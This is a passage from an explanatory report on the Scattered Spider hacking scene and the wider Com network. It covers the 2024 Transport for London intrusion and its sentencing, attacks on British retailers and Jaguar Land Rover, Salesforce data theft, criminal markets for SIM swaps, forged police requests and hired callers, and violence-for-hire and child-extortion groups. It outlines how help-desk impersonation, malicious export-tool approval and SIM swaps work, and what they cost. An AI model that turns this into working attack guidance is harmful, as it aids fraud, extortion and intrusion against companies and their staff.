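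Okta also advises companies to configure help-desk accounts so that they can't reset administrator accounts. A caller who fooled an agent could then get into an ordinary employee's account, but not an administrator account, which controls everyone else's. Of all these measures, this one probably offers the most protection for the least trouble, because companies have few administrators and the limit doesn't depend on anyone's judgement during a call.

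Neither the joint advisory nor Okta's warning gives figures for how many attacks any of these measures stops. Cloudflare's escape in 2022 is good evidence that hardware keys work against fake login pages, but that attack didn't involve a help desk. The case for the help-desk checks rests on how the attack works and on incidents such as the one at Clorox. If Clorox's allegations are correct, the agents didn't follow a sensible written procedure, which is a reason to have software enforce the check wherever possible. Strict checks also take up honest employees' time. A company with staff as forgetful as MGM's couldn't verify every one of them by video call, but it could keep the slowest checks for the accounts that would do the most damage if attackers took them over.

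## The attacks since 2024: London transport, British retailers and mass data theft

In August 2024 hackers broke into Transport for London (TfL), the authority that runs the capital's Underground and buses. They started with partial login details for TfL employees from well-known criminal marketplaces and forums, then used social engineering to request a reset of the second proof of identity. The reset took several attempts, according to a senior officer of Britain's National Crime Agency quoted in Infosecurity Magazine (2026). Computer Weekly's *Scattered Spider hackers sentenced over TfL attack* reports that the hackers deceived TfL's help desk, a method Okta had warned its customers about a year earlier.

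### Four days inside Transport for London

Owen Flowers and Thalha Jubair, who were 17 and 18 at the time of the attack, pleaded guilty in June 2026 on the day their trial was due to start. The most authoritative account of the attack is the judge's sentencing remarks, *R v Flowers and Jubair*, published by the Judiciary of England and Wales. According to the remarks, the pair and others the court could not identify gained access to Transport for London's systems at "increasingly high levels" between 31 August and 3 September 2024. They combined social engineering with sophisticated software and covered their tracks as they went.

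The judge deliberately left out the technical detail. Prosecutors told the court that the two had gained the highest level of administrative access and worked for up to 16 hours a day, according to Eastern Eye's *Teen hackers who nearly crippled London transport jailed after £29m cyberattack*. At one stage they could have locked staff out or shut down large parts of the network.

They stopped only when TfL cut off all remote access to its systems and disconnected its computers from the internet, measures the judge called "extreme and desperate". TfL's executives had rehearsed a cyberattack in June 2023. Its technology chief, Shashi Verma, told a committee of the London Assembly, which scrutinises the city's government, that the exercise had settled in advance who could take which decisions. The GLA Oversight Committee's *Cybersecurity* (2026) also records him saying that even on the tenth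 day, managers could not tell whether the incident was over.

Trains and buses ran throughout, but 148 TfL systems became inoperable, according to the National Crime Agency. Much of the disruption to other services came from TfL's own decision to shut systems down, as it had at MGM a year earlier. Passengers lost live Tube information and could not see their journey history online. Dial-a-Ride, which carries disabled Londoners, temporarily lost its booking service. TfL also stopped accepting applications for the photocards that give children, students and care leavers cheaper travel. Some of them had to pay full fares and wait for refunds, and the committee found that this caused real hardship. TfL had cleared the backlog by March 2025, after processing more than 350,000 cards.

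The judge said 27,000 people had to reset their passwords, while an earlier National Crime Agency statement gave 28,000. Employees had to do this in person at a TfL office, where someone checked their identity. The precaution was expensive but reasonable, because the intrusion had begun with a fraudulent reset and TfL could not safely issue new logins by telephone.

The attackers also downloaded customer data, and estimates of how much have grown. TfL first wrote to about 5,000 people because the hackers might have seen their refund records, including bank account numbers. It later notified all 7,113,429 customers whose email addresses it had. The BBC obtained a copy of the database and estimated that it covered around 10 million people, according to National Technology News' *TfL breach exposed personal data of around 10 million people*. The copy had nearly 15 million rows, some apparently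 duplicates. The 7 million and 10 million figures are compatible, since TfL could not email people whose addresses it didn't have.

### What the attack cost

Three figures for the cost to TfL are in circulation, and they count different things:

- £25 million is the judge's figure for remedial work. It leaves out the cost of protecting TfL against similar attacks in future. CTV News' *UK court jails young hackers for London transport cyberattack* attributes it to "revised calculations".
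- £29 million is what the National Crime Agency calls loss and recovery costs. Eastern Eye describes this sum as covering stronger defences as well as repairs, which would explain the gap between it and the judge's figure, though neither the judge nor the agency published a breakdown.
- £39 million adds £10 million of income that TfL claims to have lost, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Prosecutors had used the higher total at an earlier hearing, as Emms (2026), in *Two men including one from Walsall admit carrying out cyber attack*, reported.

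An older estimate of £32 million, cited by the London Assembly committee, comes from TfL's board papers of March 2025. The judge's figure is the safest one for the repair bill, and £39 million is closer to TfL's whole loss if its claim for lost income is right. Neither includes other people's losses, such as the "loss of livelihood" that prosecutors described for those who depend on licences from TfL.

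The National Crime Agency gave a far larger number, £56 billion, as an upper estimate of what the British economy would have lost if the hackers had shut down the transport network. The judge called this "a highly speculative exercise" because it depended on consequences that "neither occurred nor were intended".

Prosecutors had some reason to raise the possibility. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Cyberhackers who targeted TfL jailed for more than five years each* cites chats in which the pair suggested they would "nuke access". But the prosecution acknowledged that only the two of them knew their ultimate aim, and accepted guilty pleas on the basis that they had been reckless about the damage. The size of the estimate is another reason for doubt. TfL carries an average of 9 million journeys a day. Even if every lost journey cost the economy £100, the network would have to stay shut for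 about two months for losses to reach £56 billion. The agency's announcement does not state how long a closure it assumed.

### The American health systems

Police arrested Flowers at home on 6 September 2024, three days after TfL had cut the hackers off. He was then breaking into two not-for-profit American healthcare providers, SSM Health and Sutter Health. The Crown Prosecution Service quoted chats in which Flowers threatened to lock their systems while acknowledging that this "might kill some 90yr old on life support". He later admitted both attacks, and Jubair faced no charge over either.

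Accounts differ on how far the intrusions got. The National Crime Agency describes the two networks as "infiltrated and damaged", but the judge found that Flowers was arrested before he could do substantive damage or copy sensitive data, and that he had got much less far than at TfL. The judge's finding deserves more weight because it determined how severely the court could punish him. The Record's *Two Scattered Spider members plead guilty over cyberattack that crippled London transit* notes that both providers reported large data breaches in 2023, a year before these intrusions, but those breaches were not part of this case.

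### What the convictions prove about Scattered Spider

The evidence against the two men is unusually strong. Flowers had recorded videos of Jubair moving through TfL's systems, and investigators found them on Flowers's laptop, along with a screenshot of a connection to TfL's network. They also tied Flowers to a remote server the attackers had used against TfL and both health providers. Prosecutors obtained further evidence against Jubair from abroad.

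A court has established who attacked TfL and the health providers, but the two men's link to Scattered Spider rests on their own words and the National Crime Agency's assessment. The judge's remarks do not include the group's name. The agency calls both men leading members, while the Crown Prosecution Service says more cautiously that they "claimed at various points" to belong. Eastern Eye reports that they used the name in messages during the attack, and that prosecutors described Scattered Spider as a pattern of behaviour more than a formal organisation. The group has no membership list, so this is about as strong as the evidence can get. US prosecutors have alleged much more, including that the group extorted at least $115 million over three years, but no court has tested that figure.

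### Marks & Spencer, Co-op and Harrods

In the spring of 2025, three British retailers disclosed attacks within ten days. The first was Marks & Spencer (M&S), which sells food and clothing. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that July that the intruders had got in on 17 April by convincingly impersonating someone, and that a third party was involved. It sounds as if the intruders again deceived a support desk, although Norman did not describe the call.

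M&S stopped taking online orders on 25 April and resumed on 10 June. Its shops stayed open, but some shelves emptied while staff tracked stock by hand. In May the company told investors to expect the attack to reduce operating profit for the year by about £300 million, before insurance and savings. Its accounts for the six months to September 2025 recorded roughly £100 million in direct costs, such as repairs and advisers, and an insurance payment of about the same size. Lost trade therefore cost M&S more than the clean-up. Norman declined to tell the committee whether M&S had paid a ransom. In July 2026, shareholders were preparing to question the board about whether M&S had made a meaningful recovery, according to *M&S to face shareholder grilling over cyber attack recovery* (Armstrong, 2026).

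Executives from Co-op, a customer-owned grocer and funeral business, told the same committee that their attacker had also posed as an employee. But Co-op took its systems offline early, and people who claimed to be the attackers complained to the BBC that this had stopped them from deploying ransomware. Deliveries to its shops still faltered for weeks. Co-op estimated that the attack reduced its sales by £206 million and its profit by £80 million in the first half of 2025.

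Co-op's early shutdown did not protect its members' data. Its chief executive confirmed that the hackers had copied the records of all 6.5 million members. TfL's shutdown likewise kept the intruders from doing more damage, but they had already taken the customer database. M&S might have lost less if it had disconnected sooner, but comparing its losses with Co-op's is only weak evidence of that, because M&S depends heavily on online clothing sales and Co-op mostly sells food in small shops.

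Harrods, the London department store, was less badly affected. It reported attempts to enter its systems and restricted internet access at its sites, but its shop and website kept trading. It did not announce a loss.

In July 2025 police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 over the three retail attacks. Krebs, citing unnamed sources, identified Flowers and Jubair among them, and The Record's *Scattered Spider hackers sentenced to 5.5 years* confirmed a year later that police had arrested both on suspicion of involvement. When the two were sentenced over the TfL attack, prosecutors had still charged nobody with the retail attacks. Their guilty pleas in the TfL case do not show that they took part in the retail attacks.

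Press reports of the sentencing nevertheless describe Scattered Spider as linked to M&S and Co-op, usually without explaining the basis for the link. The London Assembly committee more cautiously wrote "reportedly linked". The connection rests on police suspicion and on the resemblance between these intrusions and earlier ones. But public warnings had described help-desk impersonation by 2025, and anyone who had read them could have tried it. The people who contacted the BBC used the name of DragonForce, a ransomware supplier, and would not say whether they were Scattered Spider.

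### Jaguar Land Rover

The attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), Britain's largest carmaker, did the most economic damage of any in this period but has the weakest connection to Scattered Spider. JLR shut down its systems at the start of September 2025. Its factories stood idle for about five weeks, and suppliers that made parts only for JLR had no one to sell them to. The government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to help JLR support these suppliers.

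JLR's accounts for the quarter to September 2025 included £196 million in exceptional costs from the attack. The widely repeated figure of £1.9 billion comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades the severity of cyber incidents. It is a modelled estimate for the whole economy, including suppliers and dealers, so it is not the cost to JLR alone. Unlike the £56 billion estimate for TfL, it is based on a shutdown that happened.

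A Telegram channel under the name Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters claimed the attack within days and posted screenshots that appeared to come from inside JLR's network. Screenshots can show that somebody had access at some point, but not that the same person caused the shutdown. The people behind the channel were trying to build a brand and had an obvious interest in taking credit for the biggest story in British business that month. When JLR disclosed the incident, it did not name an attacker or explain how the intruders got in. No conviction, charge or detailed technical account supports the channel's claim. The claim may be true, but an argument about what these hackers can do to a national economy should not depend on it.

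### From locked systems to stolen records

M&S and JLR lost money mainly because they could not trade. That same year, callers also stole data from dozens of other companies that kept operating.

Their target was business software that companies rent and use over the internet. Salesforce alone holds names, contact details and sales histories for many large firms. In June 2025 Google's security researchers described callers who posed as IT support and persuaded employees to connect an altered version of Salesforce's own bulk export tool to the company's Salesforce account. Once an employee with the necessary permission had approved the tool, the thieves could copy the records without exploiting any flaw in Salesforce. They sometimes waited months before demanding money.

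In August 2025 thieves reached far more companies without telephoning anyone. They stole access tokens from Drift, an online chat product that many firms had linked to their Salesforce accounts. These tokens let one program log in to another without a password, so hardware keys and cautious help desks would not have stopped their misuse. Google estimated that the theft could have affected more than 700 organisations.

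In October, Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters opened a leak site that named 39 Salesforce customers and demanded payment from both Salesforce and the victims. Salesforce refused, and the group published data from several of the companies, including the airline Qantas.

The attackers claimed these thefts, but Google was more cautious about who had done what. It tracked the callers and the token thieves under separate labels, and suggested that the callers might resemble Scattered Spider simply because they moved in the same circles. That is compatible with an alliance whose members pool their stolen data, but it does not show that any particular member of Scattered Spider made the calls.

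Data theft can be easier than encrypting a company's servers, which requires attackers to move through its network, find the machines that matter and avoid notice until they finish. To steal data from rented software, they may need only one employee's login and an export. They can also repeat the approach at other companies, because thousands of firms use the same few products.

The drawback is that the victim feels less pressure. A company that can still sell its goods has time to consult lawyers and consider whether to pay for a thief's promise to delete the stolen data. Caesars had paid for such a promise and could not guarantee that the thieves would keep it. Salesforce's refusal to pay suggests that large firms had begun to decide these promises weren't worth buying, though companies that pay quietly don't appear in the public record.

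A few weeks after the Salesforce leaks, the alliance announced its own ransomware, ShinySp1d3r, so data-only extortion was an addition to encryption rather than a replacement for it. Data-only extortion is easier to carry out. A buyer would need a persuasive caller for an afternoon to get a company's customer records, but a skilled crew for days to shut the company down.

### The callers of 2026

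The group of callers that Okta tied to the INCEPTION leak site works in much the same way. Okta has followed the group, which it labels O-UNC-053, since March 2026. The group's targets include hospitals, insurers, hotels, law firms and games companies, and The Hacker News lists half a dozen more industries.

A caller guides an employee through a fake login page and talks them into approving any request that appears on their phone. The attackers then copy data from the company's rented software and threaten to publish it. Their web addresses used to pose as help desks or claims departments. In October 2026 they began using addresses that combine the target's name with the word "legal", often registered within a day of the attack. Palo Alto Networks, another security firm, has counted more than 70 of these addresses since then.

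The change of theme may be a response to better defences, but this is a guess, as Okta reported the change without explaining it. Employees have had three years of warnings about calls from IT support, and fewer about calls that seem to concern a legal matter. Like the 2022 kit, the fake pages cannot defeat phishing-resistant logins.

Data stolen from the callers' targets appeared first on the ShinyHunters leak site and, from 16 November 2026, on INCEPTION, so Okta inferred that the callers had changed their name. The inference is reasonable, but it does not identify the callers, and Okta's findings, as The Hacker News reported them, do not connect the callers to Scattered Spider. Their methods are familiar, but by late 2026 so many crews were using them that a deceptive phone call was poor evidence of who was calling.

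## How the work is bought and sold

Crews hire people to make their phone calls, which is one reason it is hard to tell who is calling. They also pay for stolen passwords, ransomware and help from their victims' employees, and some crews sell services to other criminals. Com members advertise much of this work on Telegram and criminal forums, where some also post prices for violence. Researchers have mostly collected asking prices, and few records show what anyone paid.

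### Phone numbers on Star Chat

The best-documented seller is Star Chat, a Telegram channel that sold SIM swaps. Its members stole logins from employees of mobile carriers, mainly T-Mobile, and used them to move customers' numbers. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that someone with the handle EarthtoStar helped run the channel from 2022. US prosecutors allege that EarthtoStar was Thalha Jubair, but no court has tested the US charges. Jubair has since admitted the attack on Transport for London.

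A buyer sent the victim's phone number and the serial number of the SIM card that would receive the victim's calls and texts. Krebs on Security (2023) analysed chat logs from three SIM-swapping groups and found prices of $1,000 to $1,500 for a T-Mobile number in the second half of 2022. Swaps at AT&T and Verizon were offered less often and frequently cost more than twice as much. EarthtoStar also sold call forwarding on AT&T lines for up to $1,200 each, which let buyers intercept login codes from banks that offer to give them by phone call.

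The sellers could deliver only while they had a working login. They posted "Tmo up!" when they got one, and one group also announced when T-Mobile had cut off the group's access. That access usually lasted less than an hour, and by the end of 2022 often less than 15 minutes. Buyers therefore needed to have already picked a victim and be ready to act at once.

Buyers of SIM swaps had some protection against fraud. Some groups advertised swaps on Telegram almost daily, and most of their advertisements offered to use a middleman trusted by both sides. Experienced criminals saw these advertisements and would have complained quickly if the swaps had failed. Many other SIM-swap offers on Telegram were scams, and channel members banned the scammers they identified.

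The three groups claimed access to T-Mobile on 104 days between mid-May and the end of 2022, or nearly every other day. Krebs on Security later attributed at least 70 of these incidents to Star Chat and described them all as break-ins. But the logs record the sellers' own claims, which T-Mobile would neither confirm nor deny. The sellers kept advertising for months to customers who could check the result within minutes, which is better evidence that the service worked.

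Star Chat's members also sold fake login pages and custom malware starting at $5,000, and posted some of their offers on Exploit, a Russian-language criminal forum. In November 2022, EarthtoStar advertised for malware developers with at least three years' experience. Around the same time, the same person was using the handle Brad to promote Star Chat's own "several years" of experience in writing malware. Star Chat's members may have been reselling other people's work or boasting, and a customer would have struggled to tell which.

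### Forged police requests

Criminals who want to identify the person behind an account can buy a fraudulent emergency data request, the kind of forged police demand that LAPSUS$ sent to collect details for SIM swaps. The seller sends it from a hijacked police or government email account, so it reaches the company from a genuine address.

These requests are cheap. In April 2021 a 14-year-old British hacker with the handle Everlynn charged $100 to $250 for each one, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2022). A month earlier, Everlynn had offered an email account at an Argentine government agency for $150, about the price of one request, though the buyer could keep using the account until somebody shut it down. KrebsOnSecurity has since identified Everlynn as Jubair, but his British convictions do not cover these sales.

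Customers were paying mainly for someone else to take the risk. Nicholas Weaver, a security specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that forging a request takes more willingness than skill, and that most criminal hackers consider it too dangerous. Members of several forums were looking for someone to send one for them.

The trade later grew. *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024), an FBI notice to companies, described an increase in forum posts about these requests as of August 2024. One seller offered American government email accounts, stolen subpoenas to make the requests look genuine, and guidance through the process. Another charged $100 to teach the method, whether or not the buyer's requests succeeded.

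Fraudulent requests for user data did not always work. Discord confirmed that it had given out data in response to requests from a hijacked police account, but PayPal refused a request that cited a child-trafficking investigation and included a case number.

### Hired callers

In 2022 the SIM-swapping channels regularly carried ads for "callers", who would deceive carriers' employees by phone. Allison Nixon of Unit 221B explained that one person talks to the employee while another runs the fake login page, and often a third uses the stolen login. The caller therefore doesn't need to know how to hack. Novices could study sample conversations posted in the channels. Nixon said the groups also advertised low-level jobs on Roblox and Minecraft, online games popular with young adolescents.

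On 22 February 2026, Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters advertised on Telegram for women to call IT help desks. The group offered $500 to $1,000 a call and promised to supply a script, according to *Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters (SLH) Kicks Off Campaign to Recruit Women*, a brief by Miller-Osborn (2026) for the monitoring company Dataminr. Miller-Osborn thought the group wanted voices that help desk staff would not expect from an attacker.

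Reports differ on when the callers would be paid. Miller-Osborn wrote that the group offered payment "upfront", and Help Net Security's *Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters seeks women for vishing attacks* also reports this. But TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are hiring women for more authentic social engineering scams* quotes the group as saying that pay depended on "success and hit rate", and adds that applicants had to answer screening questions. All three reports rely on posts that Dataminr collected, so the agreement between two of them doesn't settle the question.

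The reports may be compatible, since the group could pay before each call and offer a higher rate to callers who had done well. Paying in advance would give the group a good reason to screen callers, because they could take the money and never make the call. Callers who are paid by results have to trust the group to pay them.

There is no public evidence that any woman took the advertised job or received the money. In October 2025 the group had offered $10 in bitcoin to anyone who would harass executives at companies it was extorting. It claimed to have paid more than $1,000, which would be about a hundred payments, but TechRadar noted that nobody could verify this.

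### Employees who sell access

Crews can bribe telecoms employees instead of deceiving them. Commsrisk's *SIM Swapping Telco Manager Paid $1,000 Plus a Percentage for Each Fraud* describes an American telecoms manager, Jonathan Katz, who pleaded guilty to giving fraudsters control of five customers' accounts. Commsrisk does not link Katz to the Com, but Mascellino (2026), citing Group-IB's research in *Scattered Spider’s Structure More Like a Cybercrime Collective*, reports that some of the people analysts class as Scattered Spider have also recruited telecoms employees. Katz's $1,000 fee alone would have taken most or all of what Star Chat's customers paid for a T-Mobile swap, which may be one reason the channel's sellers preferred to steal logins.

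In November 2025, Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters offered employees of large companies a share of any ransom in return for access to their employers' networks, Krebs reported. Around the same time, CrowdStrike fired an employee for allegedly sharing screenshots of internal systems with the group. CrowdStrike said the group had not compromised its systems.

Under an offer like this, the crew pays the employee only if the victim pays. The employee takes the greater risk, because the crew knows who the employee is and may lie about the ransom or keep all of it.

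People who work for victims after an attack can also be useful to attackers. The Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple US Victims Sentenced* describes Angelo Martino, whose employer negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims. Attackers who used ALPHV/BlackCat ransomware paid Martino to reveal the clients' negotiating positions so that they could demand as much as possible. Waqas's *US Ransomware Negotiator Suspected of Helping ShinyHunters Extort Victims* reported in October 2026 that federal investigators suspected a negotiator of helping to run an extortion site aimed at nearly 100 organisations, but the allegation remains unproven.

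### Partnerships with ransomware gangs

Scattered Spider often works with DragonForce, according to Rapid7's *Q2 2025 Ransomware Trends Analysis*, but its first ransomware partner was ALPHV, in mid-2023. Until then, according to Microsoft, Eastern European ransomware gangs had refused to do business with native English speakers. At first, Scattered Spider used only ALPHV's leak site, threatening to publish victims' data there, but it soon began encrypting their systems as well.

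The clearest evidence of ALPHV's terms comes from affiliates other than Scattered Spider. Martino and two other Americans in the security industry agreed to give the gang's administrators 20 per cent of any ransom in return for the ransomware and the use of ALPHV's extortion platform, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple US Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. One victim paid them about $1.2 million. On those terms, the gang would have received about $240,000 and each of the three men about $320,000. Scattered Spider may have negotiated a different rate.

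An affiliate also has to trust the gang with the money. GuidePoint Security's *RansomSnub* recounts how ALPHV shut down after cheating an affiliate out of millions of dollars. A newer gang, RansomHub, attracted experienced affiliates by letting them collect ransoms directly or by splitting each payment as it was made. Krebs reports that members of Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters have used software from suppliers including RansomHub and another gang, Qilin.

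DragonForce also takes 20 per cent, and in return it runs the infrastructure, provides technical support and hosts the leak site, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *DragonForce Engages in "Turf War" for Ransomware Dominance*. It has called itself a cartel since March 2025. Sophos' *DragonForce targets rivals in a play for dominance* rejects the term because in practice DragonForce rents its services to affiliates who operate under their own brands. Sophos' *Ransomware groups evolve affiliate models* adds that affiliates don't have to use DragonForce's ransomware, so the service could also suit a crew that only steals data.

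With ShinySp1d3r, Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters moved to the other side of this trade and offered ransomware of its own to affiliates.

In each of these partnerships, the crew finds the victim and pays the ransomware gang a share of the proceeds for using its tools. The gang does not hire the crew to attack a particular company.

### What twenty calls would cost

At the rate advertised in February 2026, twenty calls would cost $10,000 to $20,000. Caesars paid a ransom of around $15 million, 750 to 1,500 times as much. If ALPHV took its usual 20% share, the remaining $12 million would still be at least 600 times the cost of the calls.

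Few victims pay as much as Caesars did. US prosecutors allege that Scattered Spider's victims paid at least $115 million in connection with 120 intrusions, an average of about $960,000 per intrusion. Twenty calls at the top rate would cost about 2 per cent of that average. The average includes victims who broke off negotiations or refused to pay, but not companies that the callers never got into.

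Failed calls could therefore change the result considerably, though the real success rate is unknown. If a crew had to make twenty calls to each of fifty companies before one let it in and paid, the calls would cost $500,000 to $1 million. That could use up an entire average ransom but would be a small part of the one Caesars paid.

The crew also has to pay for more than the calls. Someone has to research the employees and sometimes buy their passwords. Someone else has to run the fake login page, and skilled people have to move through the network and steal the data. These people may want a share of the ransom, which would cost the crew far more than the callers' fees.

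Criminals also don't keep everything a victim pays. Part of the Caesars ransom, for example, was frozen. Criminals may lose money to each other too. The FBI reports that Com members who boast about their cryptocurrency balances often become targets for theft.

A client who wanted to cause damage would care more about the victim's loss than about the ransom. MGM lost about $100 million, at least 5,000 times the price of twenty calls. But the calls would only have given the client a chance of getting a login, and the client would still have needed people who could take control of MGM's systems.

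### How far they are hireable

Judging by the chat logs, Star Chat could be hired for T-Mobile swaps, because it advertised its prices openly and apparently delivered. Sellers of emergency data requests also publicly advertised their service and prices, but their results were less certain. Both would work for strangers without needing to know who they were or why they wanted the work done.

The evidence on break-ins at large companies, by contrast, mostly shows crews that choose their own targets and look for partners or staff. In May 2022 EarthtoStar asked for partners to help steal data from telecoms companies and call centres. A month later, an account that appears to belong to the same person offered to discuss payment for help getting deeper into one company's network. The advertisement for women callers also came from a crew that was hiring. Published accounts of the convictions over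 Scattered Spider's attacks don't mention any outside client ordering the break-ins.

Microsoft's history of the group suggests that it moved away from selling services. In 2022 it made money by selling SIM swaps to other criminals and stealing cryptocurrency. By early 2023 it was extorting companies, and by the middle of that year it had joined ALPHV. The likely reason is money, since a T-Mobile swap earned at most $1,500, while the prosecutors' figures imply an average of about $960,000 per corporate intrusion.

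Anyone who wanted to hire such a crew would be competing with those earnings. A client could reduce the price by letting the crew keep the ransom, but the crew would then have its own reasons to negotiate with the victim and to stop once the victim paid. This might suit a client who only cared which company the crew attacked, but it would work much less well for a client with other aims.

The public evidence may understate how much work these crews do for clients. Researchers can read advertisements in open channels, but a private commission would leave less trace, and an attack carried out for a client could look like ordinary extortion. The detailed price lists are also old, mostly from 2021 and 2022. Telegram banned Star Chat in March 2025, though the FBI still described a trade in technical services that July.

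A buyer would also have no quick way to check a crew's record, such as a claim to have broken into a casino. Group-IB concluded that Scattered Spider consists of independent clusters with no shared leadership, and found no evidence that the people behind the 0ktapus phishing carried out the attacks on M&S and Co-op. Sekoia found that ShinyHunters had repeatedly claimed larger thefts than its victims later confirmed.

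Callers are probably the easiest people to hire for a corporate attack. But a client who hired only a caller would still have to choose the company, research its employees, write the script and have someone ready to use the login before the real employee noticed.

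## The overlap with violent Com networks

Com members sell violence as well as phone calls and stolen logins. The trade in violence began among SIM swappers. The groups that abuse children have a different history, but they share many platforms with the hackers and sometimes buy their services.

### How thieves became targets

Com members measure success in stolen money and like to show it off. *The Dark Nexus Between Harm Groups and ‘The Com’* (Krebs, 2024) describes leading members arguing constantly over who has the most cryptocurrency. Several Telegram channels kept a leaderboard of the 100 richest SIM swappers. According to the FBI, members share their screens to show profits that sometimes reach millions of dollars. Robbers can use these displays to choose targets.

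Thieves also make convenient victims, because they can hardly ask the police to recover stolen money. Sometimes the robber uses another SIM swap. That won't work against someone who keeps a wallet's seed phrase on paper, but the robber can threaten that person instead. The FBI lists kidnapping, torture, firearms and threats against relatives among the methods Com members use to steal cryptocurrency. An insult or membership of a rival group can also be enough to provoke an attack.

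People who quarrel online may live far apart, so they hire somebody near the victim. In October 2023 Krebs reported that Patrick McGovern-Allen, a 22-year-old from New Jersey, had received more than 13 years in prison for his part in a firebombing and a shooting at homes in Pennsylvania. The FBI's warrant linked him to cybercriminals who settled disputes by paying for attacks on rivals. In *Tracking Peter Stokes and The Com*, Zetter calls his business violence as a service, the usual name for assaults and similar acts sold online. It included "bricking", which means throwing a brick or petrol bomb through someone's window.

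By July 2025 the FBI considered violence for hire a market in its own right, and other parts of the Com had adopted the same methods of retaliation. The services range from bricking to stabbings, kidnappings and shootings. Groups that sell them also advertise on social media for people to carry them out, so a customer may never deal with the attacker.

The FBI didn't publish the prices or estimate how many orders the sellers fulfil. McGovern-Allen's conviction shows that some attacks do happen. But a customer who paid for one that never happened would have as little recourse as the robbed thief, and such complaints rarely reach a court.

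### Swatting for hire

Swatting is easier to arrange than an assault because nobody has to go near the victim. CyberScoop's *Internet infamy drives The Com's crime sprees* reports that researchers at Unit 221B traced a series of hoax calls, several of them in Henrico County, Virginia, to someone they believe is a 14-year-old boy in Manchester, England.

IRL Com groups swat people for money and for the attention that a dramatic police response brings. Their leaders may also discipline a member who disobeys by sending armed police to the home of the member or the member's family.

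The FBI (2025) reports that Com members use swatting as a distraction during cryptocurrency thefts and, in its notice on Hacker Com, during corporate intrusions. A person with armed police at the door is unlikely to notice that their phone has lost its signal, or to call the carrier in time to save their money. It is less obvious how a hoax call would help an intruder in a company's network, unless it drew security staff away from their screens. The FBI described no examples, so outsiders can't judge how well the tactic works.

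Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters has used swatting to pressure companies it is extorting. Krebs reported in February 2026 that the group harassed, threatened and swatted executives and their families. Unit 221B's *Harassment, Scare Tactics, & Why Victims Should Never Pay ShinyHunters* says the group has also swatted corporate headquarters, and warns that long negotiations can increase the danger to staff. This is the most direct connection between corporate data theft and physical danger, because the same group is responsible for both.

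### 764 and Extortion Com

Members of Extortion Com groups gain a child's trust, often by pretending to be in love, and then use threats to make the child produce sexual images or self-harm. They keep the recordings and use them to demand more. CyberScoop reported that most victims known to the FBI are 10 to 17 years old, and some were 9.

The best-known of these groups is 764. Its founder, a Texas teenager called Bradley Cadenhead, is serving an 80-year sentence for possessing child sexual abuse material, according to The Week's *The Com network and rise of nihilistic terrorism*. Krebs lists more than a dozen other groups, including CVLT. Otto (2026) reports in *British man sentenced to more than 14 years in Com network sextortion case* that a British court sentenced Beau-Jack Mensforth, aged 20, to 14 and a half years in November 2026. Mensforth had pleaded guilty to 17 charges, including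 blackmail, and admitted recruiting others for a group that prosecutors said targeted young girls.

The Finnish researcher Malkki writes in *Is “nihilistic violent extremism” actually violent extremism?* that most perpetrators were victims first or acted under pressure. Groups threaten members who refuse to take part, which makes it hard to leave.

European police treat these groups as a form of extremism. Europol (2026), the EU's police agency, says the Com has a "misanthropic and nihilistic worldview" in which violence is often an end in itself. Some factions want to hasten the collapse of society, but the network has no common ideology. Members gain status by causing harm or forcing others to cause it, and they record it as proof.

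In June and July 2026, Europol and a Spanish intelligence centre led an operation against the network's online material, with investigators from nine countries. They asked platforms to review an estimated 4,340 web links, but that figure doesn't measure how many were removed. Europol did not report any arrests from the operation, though it hoped to find new leads for investigators. Europol has also coordinated a separate effort, Project Compass, since January 2025. In its first year, police from 28 countries made 30 arrests and linked another 179 people to the Com, according to eSecurity Planet's *Europol Operation Targets Online Network Exploiting Minors*.

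American prosecutors have also drawn on terrorism law. In December 2023 they charged Kalana Limkin, an 18-year-old from Hawaii, over images of child abuse, and the complaint described 764's activities as meeting the legal definition of domestic terrorism. Mark Rasch, a former federal prosecutor who now works for Unit 221B, told Krebs that this approach can give investigators extra powers and lead to heavier penalties, but he warned that an actual terrorism charge would be harder to prove.

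Malkki doubts that extremism is the right category and prefers the term "violence-focused online communities". These groups borrow far-right and satanic symbols, but apparently more for shock and status than from conviction, which also makes it harder to guess whether they would knowingly help a hostile AI. The label matters in practice because programmes designed to talk people out of an ideology may not help a child who joined under threat.

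### Are they the same people?

According to the FBI, some members use money from hacking to take part in Extortion Com. If so, the connection goes beyond sharing a chat platform. But the bureau's notice includes no cases or numbers, so the public evidence is mainly about individuals.

One of them is a Telegram user called Holy, who offered journalists interviews about the MGM attack. Krebs found the same account in channels devoted to extorting young people, including one where Holy asked for the current handles of several core members of 764. Krebs identified the user as a 17-year-old former member of LAPSUS$ whom British police had arrested in July 2024 in a joint investigation with the FBI into the MGM hack.

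Krebs matched the account by its user ID number, which is much better evidence than a shared nickname because it stays the same when the owner changes handles. The match places the account in a channel but doesn't show that its owner abused anyone. Krebs reported no charges over the extortion channels.

A second example comes from the 2024 thefts from Snowflake customers, in which hackers tried to extort more than 160 organisations. Krebs traced one of the people who claimed these thefts to a well-known SIM swapper, and said this user split their time between fraud channels and groups that harass and stalk people. The thefts are not usually attributed to Scattered Spider, so they are better evidence about the wider Com.

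Some of the people in Krebs's investigation have criminal convictions, though for narrower conduct than he reported. James McCarty and Kya Nelson broke into a dozen people's home security cameras, sent armed police to the houses and recorded what happened. Both received seven-year sentences. Krebs also reported that they had been active in CVLT, where they harassed and exploited young teenagers, but the swatting convictions did not cover that conduct.

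Conor Fitzpatrick ran a large forum for stolen databases. After a search of his home, prosecutors added charges of possessing child sexual abuse images. Possessing such images would not make someone a member of an extortion group, so these charges alone do not show an overlap between hackers and the violent Com networks.

These cases show that hacking and swatting can go together. They are weaker evidence that the people who break into large companies also abuse children. Courts sentenced Buchanan, Urban, Flowers and Jubair for hacking, fraud and related crimes, not for violence or child abuse. Krebs linked Urban's online identities to a scene where theft rings hired strangers to attack their rivals, but that doesn't show that Urban ordered an attack.

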